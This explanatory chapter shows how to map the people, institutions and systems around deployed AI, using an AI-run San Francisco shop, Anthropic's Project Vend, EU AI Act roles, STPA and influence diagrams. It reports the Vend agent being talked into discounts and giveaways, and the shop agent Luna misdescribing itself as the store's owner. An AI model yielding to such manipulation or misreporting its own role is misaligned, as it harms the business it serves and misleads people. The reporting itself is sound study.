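# Mapping the People, Institutions and Other Systems Around an AI System

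## What surrounds a deployed AI system

People, organisations and other software surround a deployed AI system, and many of them change what they do because of it. A map of actors records who they are, each one's goals, what each can see and do, and how they and the system influence one another. The map is useful because a developer can test a system thoroughly on its own and still not foresee how it will perform among customers who bargain and staff who skip instructions. Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that an AI agent has run since April 2026, is small enough to map almost completely.

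### A shop and the actors around it

The agent, Luna, is a language model that acts through email, a phone line, security cameras and a company card. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reports that the startup Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set prices and hours, and hired the staff. The resulting shop had empty front windows, no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026).

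Clerks work closest to Luna, the AI system that runs the store. They greet customers and restock shelves while Luna handles pricing and orders, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Customers pick up a corded phone to tell Luna what they are buying. Suppliers ship goods, but some stop replying, according to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a page written in Luna's voice. The landlord collects $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over the lease, based on the rent reported in Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*.

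Other actors rarely or never enter the shop. Anthropic develops Claude, the model inside Luna. Reporters write about the shop, and public agencies issue its permits and enforce the wage laws. Andon Labs, which pays for the shop, earns its money by testing leading labs' AI models on real-world tasks. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that the company aims to document what agents do with real money and authority, and does not regard the shop as a commercial venture. The shop can therefore be useful to Andon Labs even if it loses money.

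Luna's account of these relations is unreliable. Andon Labs holds Andon Market's lease and employs its staff, but in an interview with Sherwood News, Luna described itself as the market's owner, with a board of advisers at Andon Labs.

### System, environment and actor

An *AI system* is a model together with the software, tools, memory and permissions through which it acts. Luna is therefore more than Claude, because the same model could not run a shop without the card and the cameras. The *environment* is everything outside the AI system that affects it or that it affects. An *actor* is a person, organisation or automated system that chooses or computes its actions from what it perceives. An *affected party* is anyone the system affects, whether or not they use it, such as someone who has never spoken to Luna but finds the shop locked because a clerk is late.

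*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) draws a wider boundary, because a change in the interface can alter results while the model stays the same. Its unit is S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the "harness" of software that manages its context and actions, E the environment, and U the user or institution that delegates authority to it. The paper keeps affected people separate from U because they can suffer consequences without having delegated anything, and so need their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy. An AI system in the narrower sense is roughly M and H. Leaving out E and U makes it easier to ask who outside the system responds to it, and how.

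"The environment" is too coarse a term for that question because it covers both shelves and customers. A shelf's capacity stays the same when Luna changes its prices, but customers may change their plans when they learn something about Luna. One visitor offered to make a YouTube video about the shop in exchange for a discount, and Luna negotiated a deal that included a free sweatshirt. An NBC News reporter then tried the same approach to get a candle, and Luna declined. A record of how often customers ask for favours predicts future requests well only while customers do not know whether asking works.

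A useful test for any person or thing around an AI system is whether they would behave differently if they learned something new about the system. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an example from an *IEEE Spectrum* article. Luna, the store's AI, repeatedly mistakes a built-in electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asks a clerk to remove it. By the tenth request, the clerk may respond differently, while the cover will be unchanged. He already ignores some instructions to check the back room because he does not want to leave the sales floor unattended.

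Actors also differ in how much they respond to the system. A landlord who collects a fixed rent has little reason to react to Luna's choice of candles unless the rent goes unpaid. The text of a statute does not react at all, so a map should represent "the law" as the legislators, agencies and courts that make and apply it.

### Five questions to ask of every actor

The map should answer five questions about each actor: what it wants, what it perceives, what it can do, how the system changes it, and how it changes the system. The short answers below cover three actors at Andon Market.

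| | A clerk | A customer | Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it want? | Steady pay, and time off when needed | Something to buy, or a look at a shop run by an AI | Findings about AI agents, and business from AI labs |
| What does it perceive? | Luna's messages and the shop floor | The goods, Luna's voice, press stories | Luna's conversation logs and the accounts |
| What can it do? | Serve, restock, ignore an instruction | Buy, bargain, leave, publish a video | Change Luna's model or instructions, overrule it, close the shop |
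| How does the system change it? | Luna assigns tasks and can recommend dismissal | Luna sets prices and grants or refuses deals | Losses use up its money; Luna's mistakes give it results to publish |
| How does it change the system? | A skipped task leaves Luna with out-of-date information | Purchases give Luna evidence of what sells | It steps in when Luna overlooks a problem |

An actor's goals are usually the hardest of these to establish, because the evidence is what it does and what it chooses to say about itself. Andon Labs describes the shop as research. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for it beyond marketing. Both readings fit the company's decision to keep a loss-making shop open and its September 2026 preview of Pion, a platform on which other people can hand their businesses to AI agents. A careful mapper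 would list both goals and look for a decision where they would lead to different choices, such as whether to publish an embarrassing failure.

### Project Vend: customers with goals of their own

Andon Labs had already run a smaller shop with Anthropic. In Project Vend, a Claude agent nicknamed Claudius sold snacks and special orders from a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its task was to run the shop profitably. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who messaged it on the workplace chat service Slack. Anthropic reports that they immediately tried to get it to misbehave.

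Customers talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, and other customers then used those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some goods away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee asked whether a 25% staff discount made sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed, announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, and was offering them again within days. The shop's value fell most steeply after Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. All of this could happen with customers who meant the shop no harm and only wanted a bargain or some fun, because Claudius was too willing to oblige them.

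For the second phase, Anthropic introduced newer models and better tools, including an inventory system that always showed Claudius what it had paid for each item. It also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as "CEO" to set targets and approve financial decisions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which gave up the entire revenue from a sale. The CEO refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but granted about eight times as many. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite the CEO.

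Even the fall in discounts is weak evidence that the CEO agent was useful, because the customers, Anthropic's employees, had begun to tire of pressing for deals and had moved on to other tricks. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them about the Onion Futures Act, a US law of 1958 that bans such contracts. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for one name for the CEO agent. Claudius accepted this and then announced that an employee called Mihir had become the actual CEO. Anthropic was also revising prompts and tools throughout, and the phases weren't clearly separated, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the CEO agent, the other changes or the customers' waning interest in discounts.

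Anthropic handed control of Claudius to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tried the set-ups from both phases. According to Slashdot, they manipulated it into giving away its entire inventory. This is only a rough check, but it suggests that the shop ran calmly in Anthropic's office partly because of the customers there. One reason Anthropic gives for running a real shop as well as simulated ones is the variety of such surprises.

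### The dismissal at Andon Market

An employee at Andon Market found the AI system's limits. By August 2026, the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, which sometimes left the shop closed for hours. Barmann recounts other episodes from Andon Labs' blog. When the employee asked to buy snacks on the company card, Luna approved and then changed its answer, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, Luna told the employee to "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

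Over several months, Luna had given the worker warnings and arranged extra training, but had gone no further. It had written an attendance policy early on and then lost track of it. Stan reports that Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna then hastily recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview.

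Shorter accounts often omit much of this. The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributes the firing to the AI alone. Its headline also presents the shop's losses as a result of the dismissal, although the shop was losing money in April. A map that separates prompting, recommending, reviewing and carrying out a decision would avoid the first mistake, and dates on its arrows would avoid the second.

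The case is poor evidence that AI managers are harsh. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. The staff are also unusually well protected, because Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. The company promises that, "for now", "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" (Fortune, 2026).

The business has done badly. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that in April Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By September the $100,000 budget was down to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGATE reporter quoted by Slashdot. One clerk, about an hour into a shift, had seen two customers and made no sales. The shop was still operating when KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*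 (2026) appeared on December 2, and Luna had moved to a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. A photograph of the checkout tablet shows an unlabeled figure of $26,247.21. If that is what remains of the budget, the losses have continued, but it could be total sales, which would give little indication of profit.

### Direct influence, indirect influence and feedback

An influence is *direct* when no other actor stands between the system and the party at the other end. Luna's order to the employee to stay in the shop was direct. An influence is *indirect* when it passes through at least one more actor. The Onion Futures Act affected Claudius indirectly. Congress passed the law, and an employee in Anthropic's office who happened to know about it sent a message that stopped the contract. Indirect influences are easy to leave off a map because the two parties may never communicate. They can also depend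 on one person. Without that employee, the law might have reached the shop only after the deal was done.

In a *feedback loop*, the system's output changes something that later changes the system. In a *reinforcing* loop, a change leads to more change in the same direction. Publicity for Andon Market seems to work this way. Reporters covered the shop because an AI runs it, its home page then advertised its appearance on the front page of the *New York Times*, and being better known made the shop's next incident more newsworthy. Barmann admits that covering the dismissal at all serves Andon Labs' interests. The publicity has done less for sales; novelty brings people in only once, according to the shop's own website.

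In a *balancing* loop, a change sets off a response that pushes against it. Losses in the first phase of Project Vend led Anthropic to make Claudius check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Quoted prices rose, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. Anthropic then had less reason to add more rules.

On a diagram, an arrow gets a plus if a rise at its start causes a rise at its end, and a minus if it causes a fall. A loop with an even number of minus signs, including zero, is reinforcing, and a loop with an odd number is balancing. In the Project Vend example, higher losses led to more rules (plus) and more rules led to lower losses (minus), so the loop is balancing.

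The strength of a loop matters as well as its sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten extra visitors create enough publicity to bring four more, who bring 1.6 more, and so on. Each round is 0.4 times the size of the last, so the total settles at 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 visitors. A reinforcing loop of this simple kind grows without limit only if each round is at least as large as the one before. If the factor is −0.5, the loop is balancing and the same formula gives 10 / (1 + 0.5), or about 7. The loop has then cancelled a third of the original change.

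Both calculations assume that every link keeps working. At Andon Market, lateness should have triggered the attendance policy, but that link depended on Luna's memory, and the lateness went uncorrected for months.

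## Finding the actors and drawing the links between them

An observer could list nearly everyone around Andon Market after a week in the shop. This is harder for an employer that buys software to rank job applicants, because the software has a chain of suppliers behind it and thousands of strangers will send it their CVs. Two public lists of roles, one American and one European, offer a starting point.

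### Roles by task and roles by law

In its framework for managing AI risk, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts actors by what they do. *Appendix A* describes ten kinds of task: design, development, deployment, operation and monitoring, testing, human factors, domain expertise, impact assessment, procurement, and governance. It adds five broader groups: third-party suppliers, end users, affected individuals and communities, the general public, and bodies that offer norms or guidance, such as standards organisations and advocacy groups. The categories overlap, so a member of an affected community may also work on design.

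These actors do not have equal standing. In NIST's *Audience* (2023), the framework's primary audience is the people who perform or manage the design, deployment, evaluation and use of AI systems, and they drive risk management. They are informed by a separate audience, "People & Planet", which includes advocacy groups, end users and people whom a system might affect. NIST is revising the framework, so this division may change.

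The EU's AI Act sorts actors by legal responsibility. The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists six kinds of "operator": provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer and distributor. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. An authorised representative carries out a provider's duties in the EU under a written mandate. An importer brings in a system that bears a foreign company's name, and a distributor passes systems along the supply chain.

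*Actors*, by Austria's telecoms and broadcasting regulator RTR, explains that the Act also mentions "users" and "affected persons" but does not count them as actors. The OECD's definitions, which *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) reproduces, similarly reserve "AI actors" for those with an active role in a system's life cycle and call everyone involved or affected a "stakeholder". A job applicant is not an actor under either definition. But applicants may change what they put in a CV once they know that software will read it, so a map of actors has to include them.

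### A CV-screening tool on both lists

Suppose the employer's tool scores each CV against a job description and shows recruiters a ranking. The seller built it on another company's language model and adjusted it using recruiters' past decisions. The Act would treat this tool as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Employment* page, that holds even if recruiters can override the ranking, because the scores are a main input to their decisions.

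| Who | On NIST's list | Among the EU's six roles |
|---|---|---|
| Company that sells the tool | Third-party supplier | Provider |
| Company whose language model it uses | Third-party supplier | Provider, of a general-purpose model |
| Employer | Procurement, deployment, governance | Deployer |
| Recruiter who reads the ranking | End user | None |
| Applicant | Affected individual | None |
| Public authority that polices the tool | Not named | None, though other articles give it powers |
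| Recruiters whose past decisions shaped the scores | Perhaps "data providers" | None |
| Software that an applicant uses to improve a CV | None | None in relation to this tool |

The European list is precise about who owes what to whom, but it leaves out most of the people involved. Some of them are still covered by the duties it sets out. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the employer must assign competent people to oversee the tool and tell applicants that they are subject to it. If the employer uses such a tool on its own workforce, it must first inform the affected workers and their representatives. Rejected applicants may also have a right to a clear explanation of the tool's part in the decision, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 22* by the law firm Freshfields. For hiring tools, the Article 26 duties begin on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's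 *Article 26*. A mapper can draw each of these duties as an arrow from the employer to someone who has no role on the list.

NIST's list has the opposite weakness. Its category of affected individuals and communities includes anyone the system affects, directly or indirectly, so in principle it covers everyone who could be harmed, but it doesn't help the mapper find them. "Applicants" is too broad to be useful, because the ranking may work well for most applicants and badly for people who spent five years caring for a parent. The mapper has to find that group another way, for example by asking which kinds of CV were rare among those that shaped the scores.

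Both lists also leave out software that acts for the people and organisations they name. The European Commission places programs that help candidates tailor their CVs outside the high-risk hiring category, because the candidate controls them, not the employer. That is sensible for assigning legal duties, but such a program still belongs on a map next to the screening tool, since it changes the text that the tool reads.

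### How a deployer becomes a provider

An employer can move from one legal role to another without intending to. The European Commission's *Article 25* page sets out three ways in which a deployer, or anyone else, takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The employer might present the screening tool to applicants under its own brand. A contract with the seller can divide up the work, but the employer still becomes a provider under the Act.
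2. It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk. This means a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. Adjusting the tool with the employer's own hiring records could qualify, depending on what the seller planned for.
3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets a general office chatbot to ranking applicants would seem to do exactly this.

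The original seller then stops being the provider of that system. It must still cooperate with the new provider by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. A seller does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The employer with the office chatbot could therefore end up with a provider's obligations but no right to the documents it needs to meet them.

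How much change counts as substantial is still unsettled. In June 2026, the think tank CERRE noted in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that AI systems change often and that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on the question. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) treats the ways one role turns into another as a separate topic, alongside the duties of each role. The practical lesson for a mapper is to attach each role to a particular system and date, because "the employer is the deployer" may be true of the tool in March but no longer true in April.

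### Where to stop

The employer can't tell from either list how far from the tool to look. One way to find out is to trace the tool's supplies back to their sources and follow its effects forward.

Working backwards, the mapper asks who provides each thing the tool needs and who could withhold or change it. CVs come from applicants and job boards. Scores come from the seller's software, which needs the language model. The model's developer needs chips, and the chain continues back to the mines that supply the raw materials. Working forwards, the mapper asks who acts on each output and whom that action affects. The ranking goes to a recruiter, who draws up an interview list. The list affects applicants, the manager who needs a colleague, and the team that will work with whoever gets the job. Rejected applicants then apply elsewhere.

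Both chains can continue indefinitely, so the mapper needs a rule for stopping. *An actor stays off the map if nothing it could plausibly do or suffer would change a decision that the map should inform.* For an employer choosing how to supervise its screening tool, this rule excludes the chip manufacturer. It keeps the developer of the language model, because an update could change the rankings overnight and the employer could respond by testing the tool again. The rule usually excludes other employers too, unless they use the same tool. In that case, an applicant whom the tool misjudges may be rejected by all of them, which makes a manual second look at one firm more valuable.

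Which actors belong on the map depends on what the map is for. An official studying the energy use of AI would keep the chip manufacturer and might ignore the interview list. Benjamin (2025), in *Centring the Margins*, notes that a map drawn for a discussion of inequality may leave out environmental harm. Benjamin accepts that every map needs limits, and asks mapmakers to set them consciously and in light of the map's purpose. In practice, that means writing down who was left off and why, so that others can disagree.

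In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed coding agents working inside a generic AI company and deliberately drew the boundary of the analysis at the edge of the company. They treated society as a higher-level stakeholder with its own losses, and argued that mixing the two levels would have made the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements. As a result, they cover harm to outsiders only in passing.

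Counting steps from the system would be simpler than judging relevance, but it would fail in cases like the onion contract at Anthropic's snack shop, where an obscure law decided the outcome. The rule above might also have failed there, because a mapper can only judge the relevance of actors who come to mind, and someone planning a snack shop is unlikely to think of onion futures.

### Control structures and the four steps of STPA

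Unlike a list of actors, a *control structure* diagram shows who can make whom do what. It places actors with more authority nearer the top, as the Finnish research centre VTT explains. Downward arrows show commands, and upward arrows show feedback about what happened.

The diagram consists of many small loops. In each one, a controller acts on a process and receives feedback from it. The controller also has beliefs about the process, which engineers call its *process model*, and a way of choosing actions based on them. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses a spacecraft lander to show how a loop can fail. The lander's legs vibrate as they unfold, and the computer receives a touchdown signal while the craft is still in the air. The computer's process model is now wrong about where the craft is, so the computer disables the thruster and the lander crashes. Disabling the thruster would have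 been the right action if the craft had landed.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such failures before they happen. Engineers developed it for fields such as aviation. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps, which would apply to the CV-screening tool roughly as follows.

1. *Name the losses.* A loss is an outcome to prevent, such as a qualified applicant missing an interview because of an error. The analyst also names hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss. One hazard here is that recruiters rely on rankings that nobody checks.
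2. *Draw the control structure.* A manager sets targets for recruiters, recruiters choose the criteria and decide whom to interview, and the seller updates the tool. Feedback travels the other way: the tool returns a ranking, and interviews show recruiters how the chosen candidates perform.
3. *Find the unsafe control actions.* For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it or to withhold it. A command can also come too early or too late, last too long, or go to the wrong place. For a recruiter, failing to override a mistaken low score is unsafe.
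4. *Write loss scenarios.* These explain why someone would take the unsafe action. Perhaps the recruiter sees only the top twenty names, or the manager rewards speed.

Drawing the diagram in the second step can expose a problem that a list of roles would hide. Recruiters learn how the people they interviewed turned out but almost nothing about the people they rejected. The diagram lacks an arrow bringing them information about wrongly rejected applicants, so a recruiter could use a bad ranking for years and believe it works.

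STPA works best where somebody is in charge. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI and lists situations it does not yet fully cover, including systems with several AI agents and systems with no single controller. An employer controls its recruiters, but nobody controls the labour market. Applicants influence the ranking without commanding anyone, and that influence does not fit naturally into a diagram of commands.

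### Diagrams of who depends on whom

Diagrams in i* (pronounced "i-star"), a modelling language from software engineering, represent such relations better. Each arrow shows that one actor needs another to reach a goal, perform a task or supply a resource. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes two linked diagrams. The Strategic Dependency model shows the actors and what each needs from the others. The Strategic Rationale model breaks a single actor's goals into smaller ones and uses plus and minus signs to mark tasks that help or hinder qualities such as security.

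In Yu's example, a user depends on an AI agent to carry out tasks, and the agent depends on one company for a language model and on others for tools. The operator depends on the agent for security, cost control and compliance with rules. A control structure would put the operator above the agent, because the operator can restrict it or switch it off. The i* diagram also shows that the operator is at risk if the agent fails. An i* diagram of the screening tool would show that the employer relies on applicants to describe themselves honestly and that applicants rely on the employer to assess them fairly, although neither side gives the other orders.

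A mapper who wants to know how an error could get past every check should draw the control structure. The i* diagram is more useful for working out who could delay the system, or who would be unable to get what they need if it failed.

### A welfare tool in a Dutch municipality

In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) at Delft University of Technology tried a control structure on Avola, a system already in use that helps caseworkers decide whether citizens qualify for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that encode the written law, so the case offers little evidence about systems that learn from data. The municipality, which the study does not name, describes Avola in a public register of its algorithms. The researchers wanted to know how much of the system an outsider could reconstruct from that register.

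Eight people took part in the study, which appeared in August 2026. Four worked for the municipality, two for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between citizens and the administration, and two for civil society organisations concerned with law and open government. Six drew maps in two three-hour workshops, one for two of the municipal staff and the other for the four participants from the ombudsman and civil society. The researchers gave them a draft map on a large sheet of paper, showing mainly what the register disclosed. Participants spent 40 minutes alone with the draft and a worksheet of 11 questions, such as where they would place themselves and what was missing. They then compared notes and continued drawing for another 40 minutes. The researchers merged the six annotated maps into one and used it for a full STPA.

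The municipal staff added the political actors. The city's aldermen had commissioned both Avola and the register, and they rely on risk assessments from staff when they decide whether to approve a system. The aldermen answer to the city council, and the staff placed the interior ministry and the two houses of parliament above the council.

The register mentioned the municipality's own complaints procedure, and civil society staff added the data protection authority, the ombudsman, the civil courts and the AI Act as other ways to complain. They doubted that ordinary citizens would manage a freedom of information request. They also asked for information that was not in the register, including who had carried out the risk assessments, which version of the software the assessments covered, and who Bizzomate, the contractor that built Avola, answered to.

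Ombudsman staff added the least, naming counsellors and support organisations for young people, whom a citizen might ask for help. But one staff member suggested that Avola might check an application against outdated records, and the researchers based their first loss scenario on that possibility.

In that scenario, a citizen applies for benefits while a government database holds an old record, because the citizen forgot to report a change or a server failed. Avola applies the rules to the wrong facts and recommends a refusal. The caseworker has the final say and could catch the mistake, but caseworkers may regard Avola as the law in software form and see no reason to doubt it. A civil society participant also suggested that a caseworker short of time might accept the recommendation rather than write a justification for disagreeing, which quality-assurance staff would check. The unsafe control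 action occurs when the caseworker accepts the recommendation, and the citizen loses benefits the law grants them.

A second scenario shows how such an error could persist. The municipality's assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights gave no error rate, and one answer described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". If staff handle each complaint separately, nobody sees a pattern or asks the contractor for a correction.

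### What the Dutch maps left out

Both scenarios are hypothetical. De Troya and colleagues report no wrongful refusal, and they found no evidence of rights violations in the municipality's assessment. They show that an outsider reading only the register would have missed these risks. It is harder to say how much the workshops contributed, because the researchers also read that internal assessment, which the public can get only by requesting it. The missing error rate came from the assessment. To isolate the workshops' contribution, another team would have to analyse Avola with the same documents but no workshops.

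None of the eight participants was a welfare applicant or a caseworker, although the first scenario depends on what caseworkers believe and how much time they have. The researchers chose ombudsman and civil society staff partly because people who suffer harm often need legal or technical help to obtain redress, and these organisations already act on their behalf. Relying on these organisations is reasonable for filing complaints but works less well for discovering what happens to applicants, since an ombudsman hears from those who complain and may never meet someone who gave up after the first letter. The researchers also left out Avola's developers because the register was their main subject.

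Ombudsman staff doubted that the exercise suited them. One called it "a completely different way of thinking" from work that starts with a person's situation. Another noticed that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map. The format may therefore explain their short list of additions better than a lack of knowledge does. An interviewer might have learned more by asking them to recount three recent cases, and could have drawn the arrows afterwards.

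No method guarantees a complete list. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025), published seven years after the handbook, lists a way to review scenarios for completeness and find gaps among the goals of its new procedure. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures from the same sources. They think the method should make each judgement open to inspection, because it cannot remove the need for judgement.

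Two people who map a system separately can estimate how many actors they have missed. Suppose one lists 12 actors, the other lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second person found 8 of the first person's 12, or two thirds. If they also found two thirds of all the actors, their 10 are two thirds of the total, which is therefore 15. Together the two have listed 14, so about one is missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent and that every actor is equally easy to find. Two managers from one office will overlook the same people, so their estimate will be too low. The method would not work for the Dutch maps, because all six participants started from the same draft.

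Gaps in a map can be informative. Benjamin argues against aiming for completeness and prefers to leave question marks on the map, for instance where a company keeps its training data secret, and then ask who decided to hide it. In the published safety frameworks of AI developers, Carlucci and colleagues found references to pausing or restricting a deployment but no named person or body with the authority to do it. Someone inside a company may well have that authority, but an outsider cannot check, so leaving that box on the map blank is more honest than guessing.

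### Whoever draws the map decides who counts

A more basic objection is that a map reflects the interests of whoever draws it, usually the organisation that runs the system. Dobbe and colleagues start from the view that every technological system is political. The people around a system want different things and have unequal power, so a designer who decides what "safe" means takes a side. This objection applies to the first step of STPA, which is to name the losses to prevent. An employer might name "we fail to fill the post", while an applicant would name "nobody read my CV". Both are legitimate starting points for the same four steps, but they lead to different safeguards.

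The Dutch register shows how this can happen without bad faith. The aldermen who commissioned Avola also commissioned the register where the public can read about it. De Troya and colleagues conclude that the register will reflect whatever concerns such political actors prioritize, and that outsiders who want more in it have to lobby for it.

Benjamin responds by openly taking sides. The mapmaker puts the people most affected at the centre, with those society most often marginalises closest to the middle, and arranges the technology around them. Benjamin maps three British systems this way, including the exam-grading algorithm of the regulator Ofqual and the welfare department's system for assessing fraud risk. The layout makes it hard to forget the students or the claimants, but someone still has to decide who is most affected. For a CV-screening tool, that could be disabled applicants,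 older applicants or people who never saw the advertisement, and the map provides no way to choose among them.

Dobbe and colleagues focus more on what happens after the first draft. They want channels through which people can object, including by *dissent*, which they define as feedback that challenges the basis on which others agreed. On this view, the mapmaker may be wrong at first, as long as the people left out can force a correction. This is the stronger reply because it does not depend on the mapmaker's good judgement, but it does require that outsiders know about the map and that their objections reach somebody who did not make the original decision. The Dutch municipality meets neither condition. Its register records that risk assessments took place but omits their findings, and a citizen's complaint about a refusal goes to the caseworker responsible for the case.

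## Modelling what each actor wants and believes

An arrow on a map of actors shows that one party affects another, but not what either will do when conditions change. To predict that, a mapper needs to know what each actor can choose, what it sees before choosing, and how it values the results. Influence diagrams record all three. Suppose an insurer's AI claims checker decides which claims to investigate. Some claimants pad their claims, perhaps by adding a camera they never owned to a list of stolen goods.

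### Drawing an influence diagram

An *influence diagram* is a graph of decisions (drawn by convention as squares), chance events (circles) and payoffs (diamonds). A payoff, or *utility*, is a number for how much an actor values an outcome. An arrow into a circle or diamond means that the event or payoff depends on whatever is at the arrow's start. An arrow into a square means that the decision-maker sees what is at the arrow's start before choosing. The arrows cannot form a loop.

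The checker's diagram takes four steps.

1. Draw a square for the decision to investigate or not.
2. Draw a circle for whether the claimant has padded the claim. For now, treat padding as a chance event with a fixed probability, like hail.
3. Draw a diamond for the checker's payoff, with arrows from the square and the circle. Investigating costs 2 and recovers 5 from a padded claim. Leaving a claim alone counts as 0.
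4. Decide what the checker sees. It cannot see padding directly, so no arrow runs from the circle to the square. A clue such as a missing receipt would get its own circle, with an arrow from padding and another to the square.

If claimants pad their claims with probability *p*, investigating is worth 5*p* − 2 to the checker on average. The checker breaks even at *p* = 0.4, loses 0.5 at *p* = 0.3 and gains 0.5 at *p* = 0.5.

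Analysts first used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses them to predict what a trained AI system will do, and requires every arrow to represent a causal effect, not just a correlation. Some AI agents build such a diagram before acting and revise it as they go, as in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025).

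### Adding the claimant's decision

Claimants, unlike hail, may respond to the checker. The mapper therefore replaces the padding circle with a second square for the claimant's decision and adds a diamond for the claimant's payoff. Each square now has an arrow to each diamond. No arrow joins the squares, because neither side sees the other's choice before choosing. The result is a *multi-agent influence diagram*, or MAID, a format that Daphne Koller and Brian Milch devised for representing games compactly.

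Much of the information in an influence diagram comes from which arrows are missing. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company's hiring algorithm and a worker who is either hard-working or lazy. The worker knows which, and decides whether to go to university. The algorithm has data on the degree but not the temperament, so there is no arrow from temperament to its decision. There is also no arrow from the degree to the company's payoff, because the company cares only whether it hires hard workers. In a game tree, the older format that branches at every possible move, a reader would have to work that out from the numbers.

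Each actor in a MAID follows a *decision rule*, which gives the probability of each option in every situation the actor can tell apart. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of rules, one for each decision-maker, such that nobody could do better by changing only their own. In symbols, for every actor *i* and every alternative rule π*ᵢ*′,

E[U*ᵢ*(π*ᵢ*, π₋*ᵢ*)] ≥ E[U*ᵢ*(π*ᵢ*′, π₋*ᵢ*)],

where U*ᵢ* is the actor's payoff, E is an average over chance events and π₋*ᵢ* stands for everyone else's rules. Nobody has to agree to an equilibrium, and everyone may dislike it.

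### The checker and the claimant in equilibrium

Padding a claim gains the claimant 4. If the checker investigates, the claimant keeps the 4 but pays a fine of 10, and so ends up 6 worse off than an honest claimant.

| | Claimant pads | Claimant is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Checker investigates | Checker 3, claimant −6 | Checker −2, claimant 0 |
| Checker does not investigate | Checker 0, claimant 4 | Checker 0, claimant 0 |

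No pair of fixed choices is stable. If claimants always pad their claims, the checker should always investigate. Claimants then do better by being honest, so the checker should stop investigating, and padding becomes worthwhile again. In equilibrium, both sides must therefore vary what they do.

Let *q* be the probability that the checker investigates. Padding is worth 4 − 10*q* to the claimant on average. A claimant always pads if this is positive and never pads if it is negative, so claimants will pad some claims and not others only if it is zero, which gives *q* = 0.4. Likewise, the checker will investigate some claims and not others only if 5*p* − 2 is zero, which gives *p* = 0.4. In equilibrium, claimants pad 40% of claims and the checker investigates 40%. Only 16% of claims are both padded and investigated.

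Each side's rate depends on the *other* side's payoffs. Suppose the insurer doubles the fine to 20. The claimant's condition becomes 4 − 20*q* = 0, so the investigation rate halves to 0.2. The padding rate stays at 0.4 because the checker's payoffs have not changed. Each investigation now deters padding more strongly, but the checker investigates less often, so padding is as tempting as before.

The insurer does not gain either. Before the change, it spent an average of 0.8 per claim on investigations and recovered 0.8. Afterwards, it spends 0.4 and recovers 0.4. Making investigations cheaper would work better. If the cost fell from 2 to 1, padding would fall to 0.2 and investigations would stay at 0.4.

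### Wrong beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs

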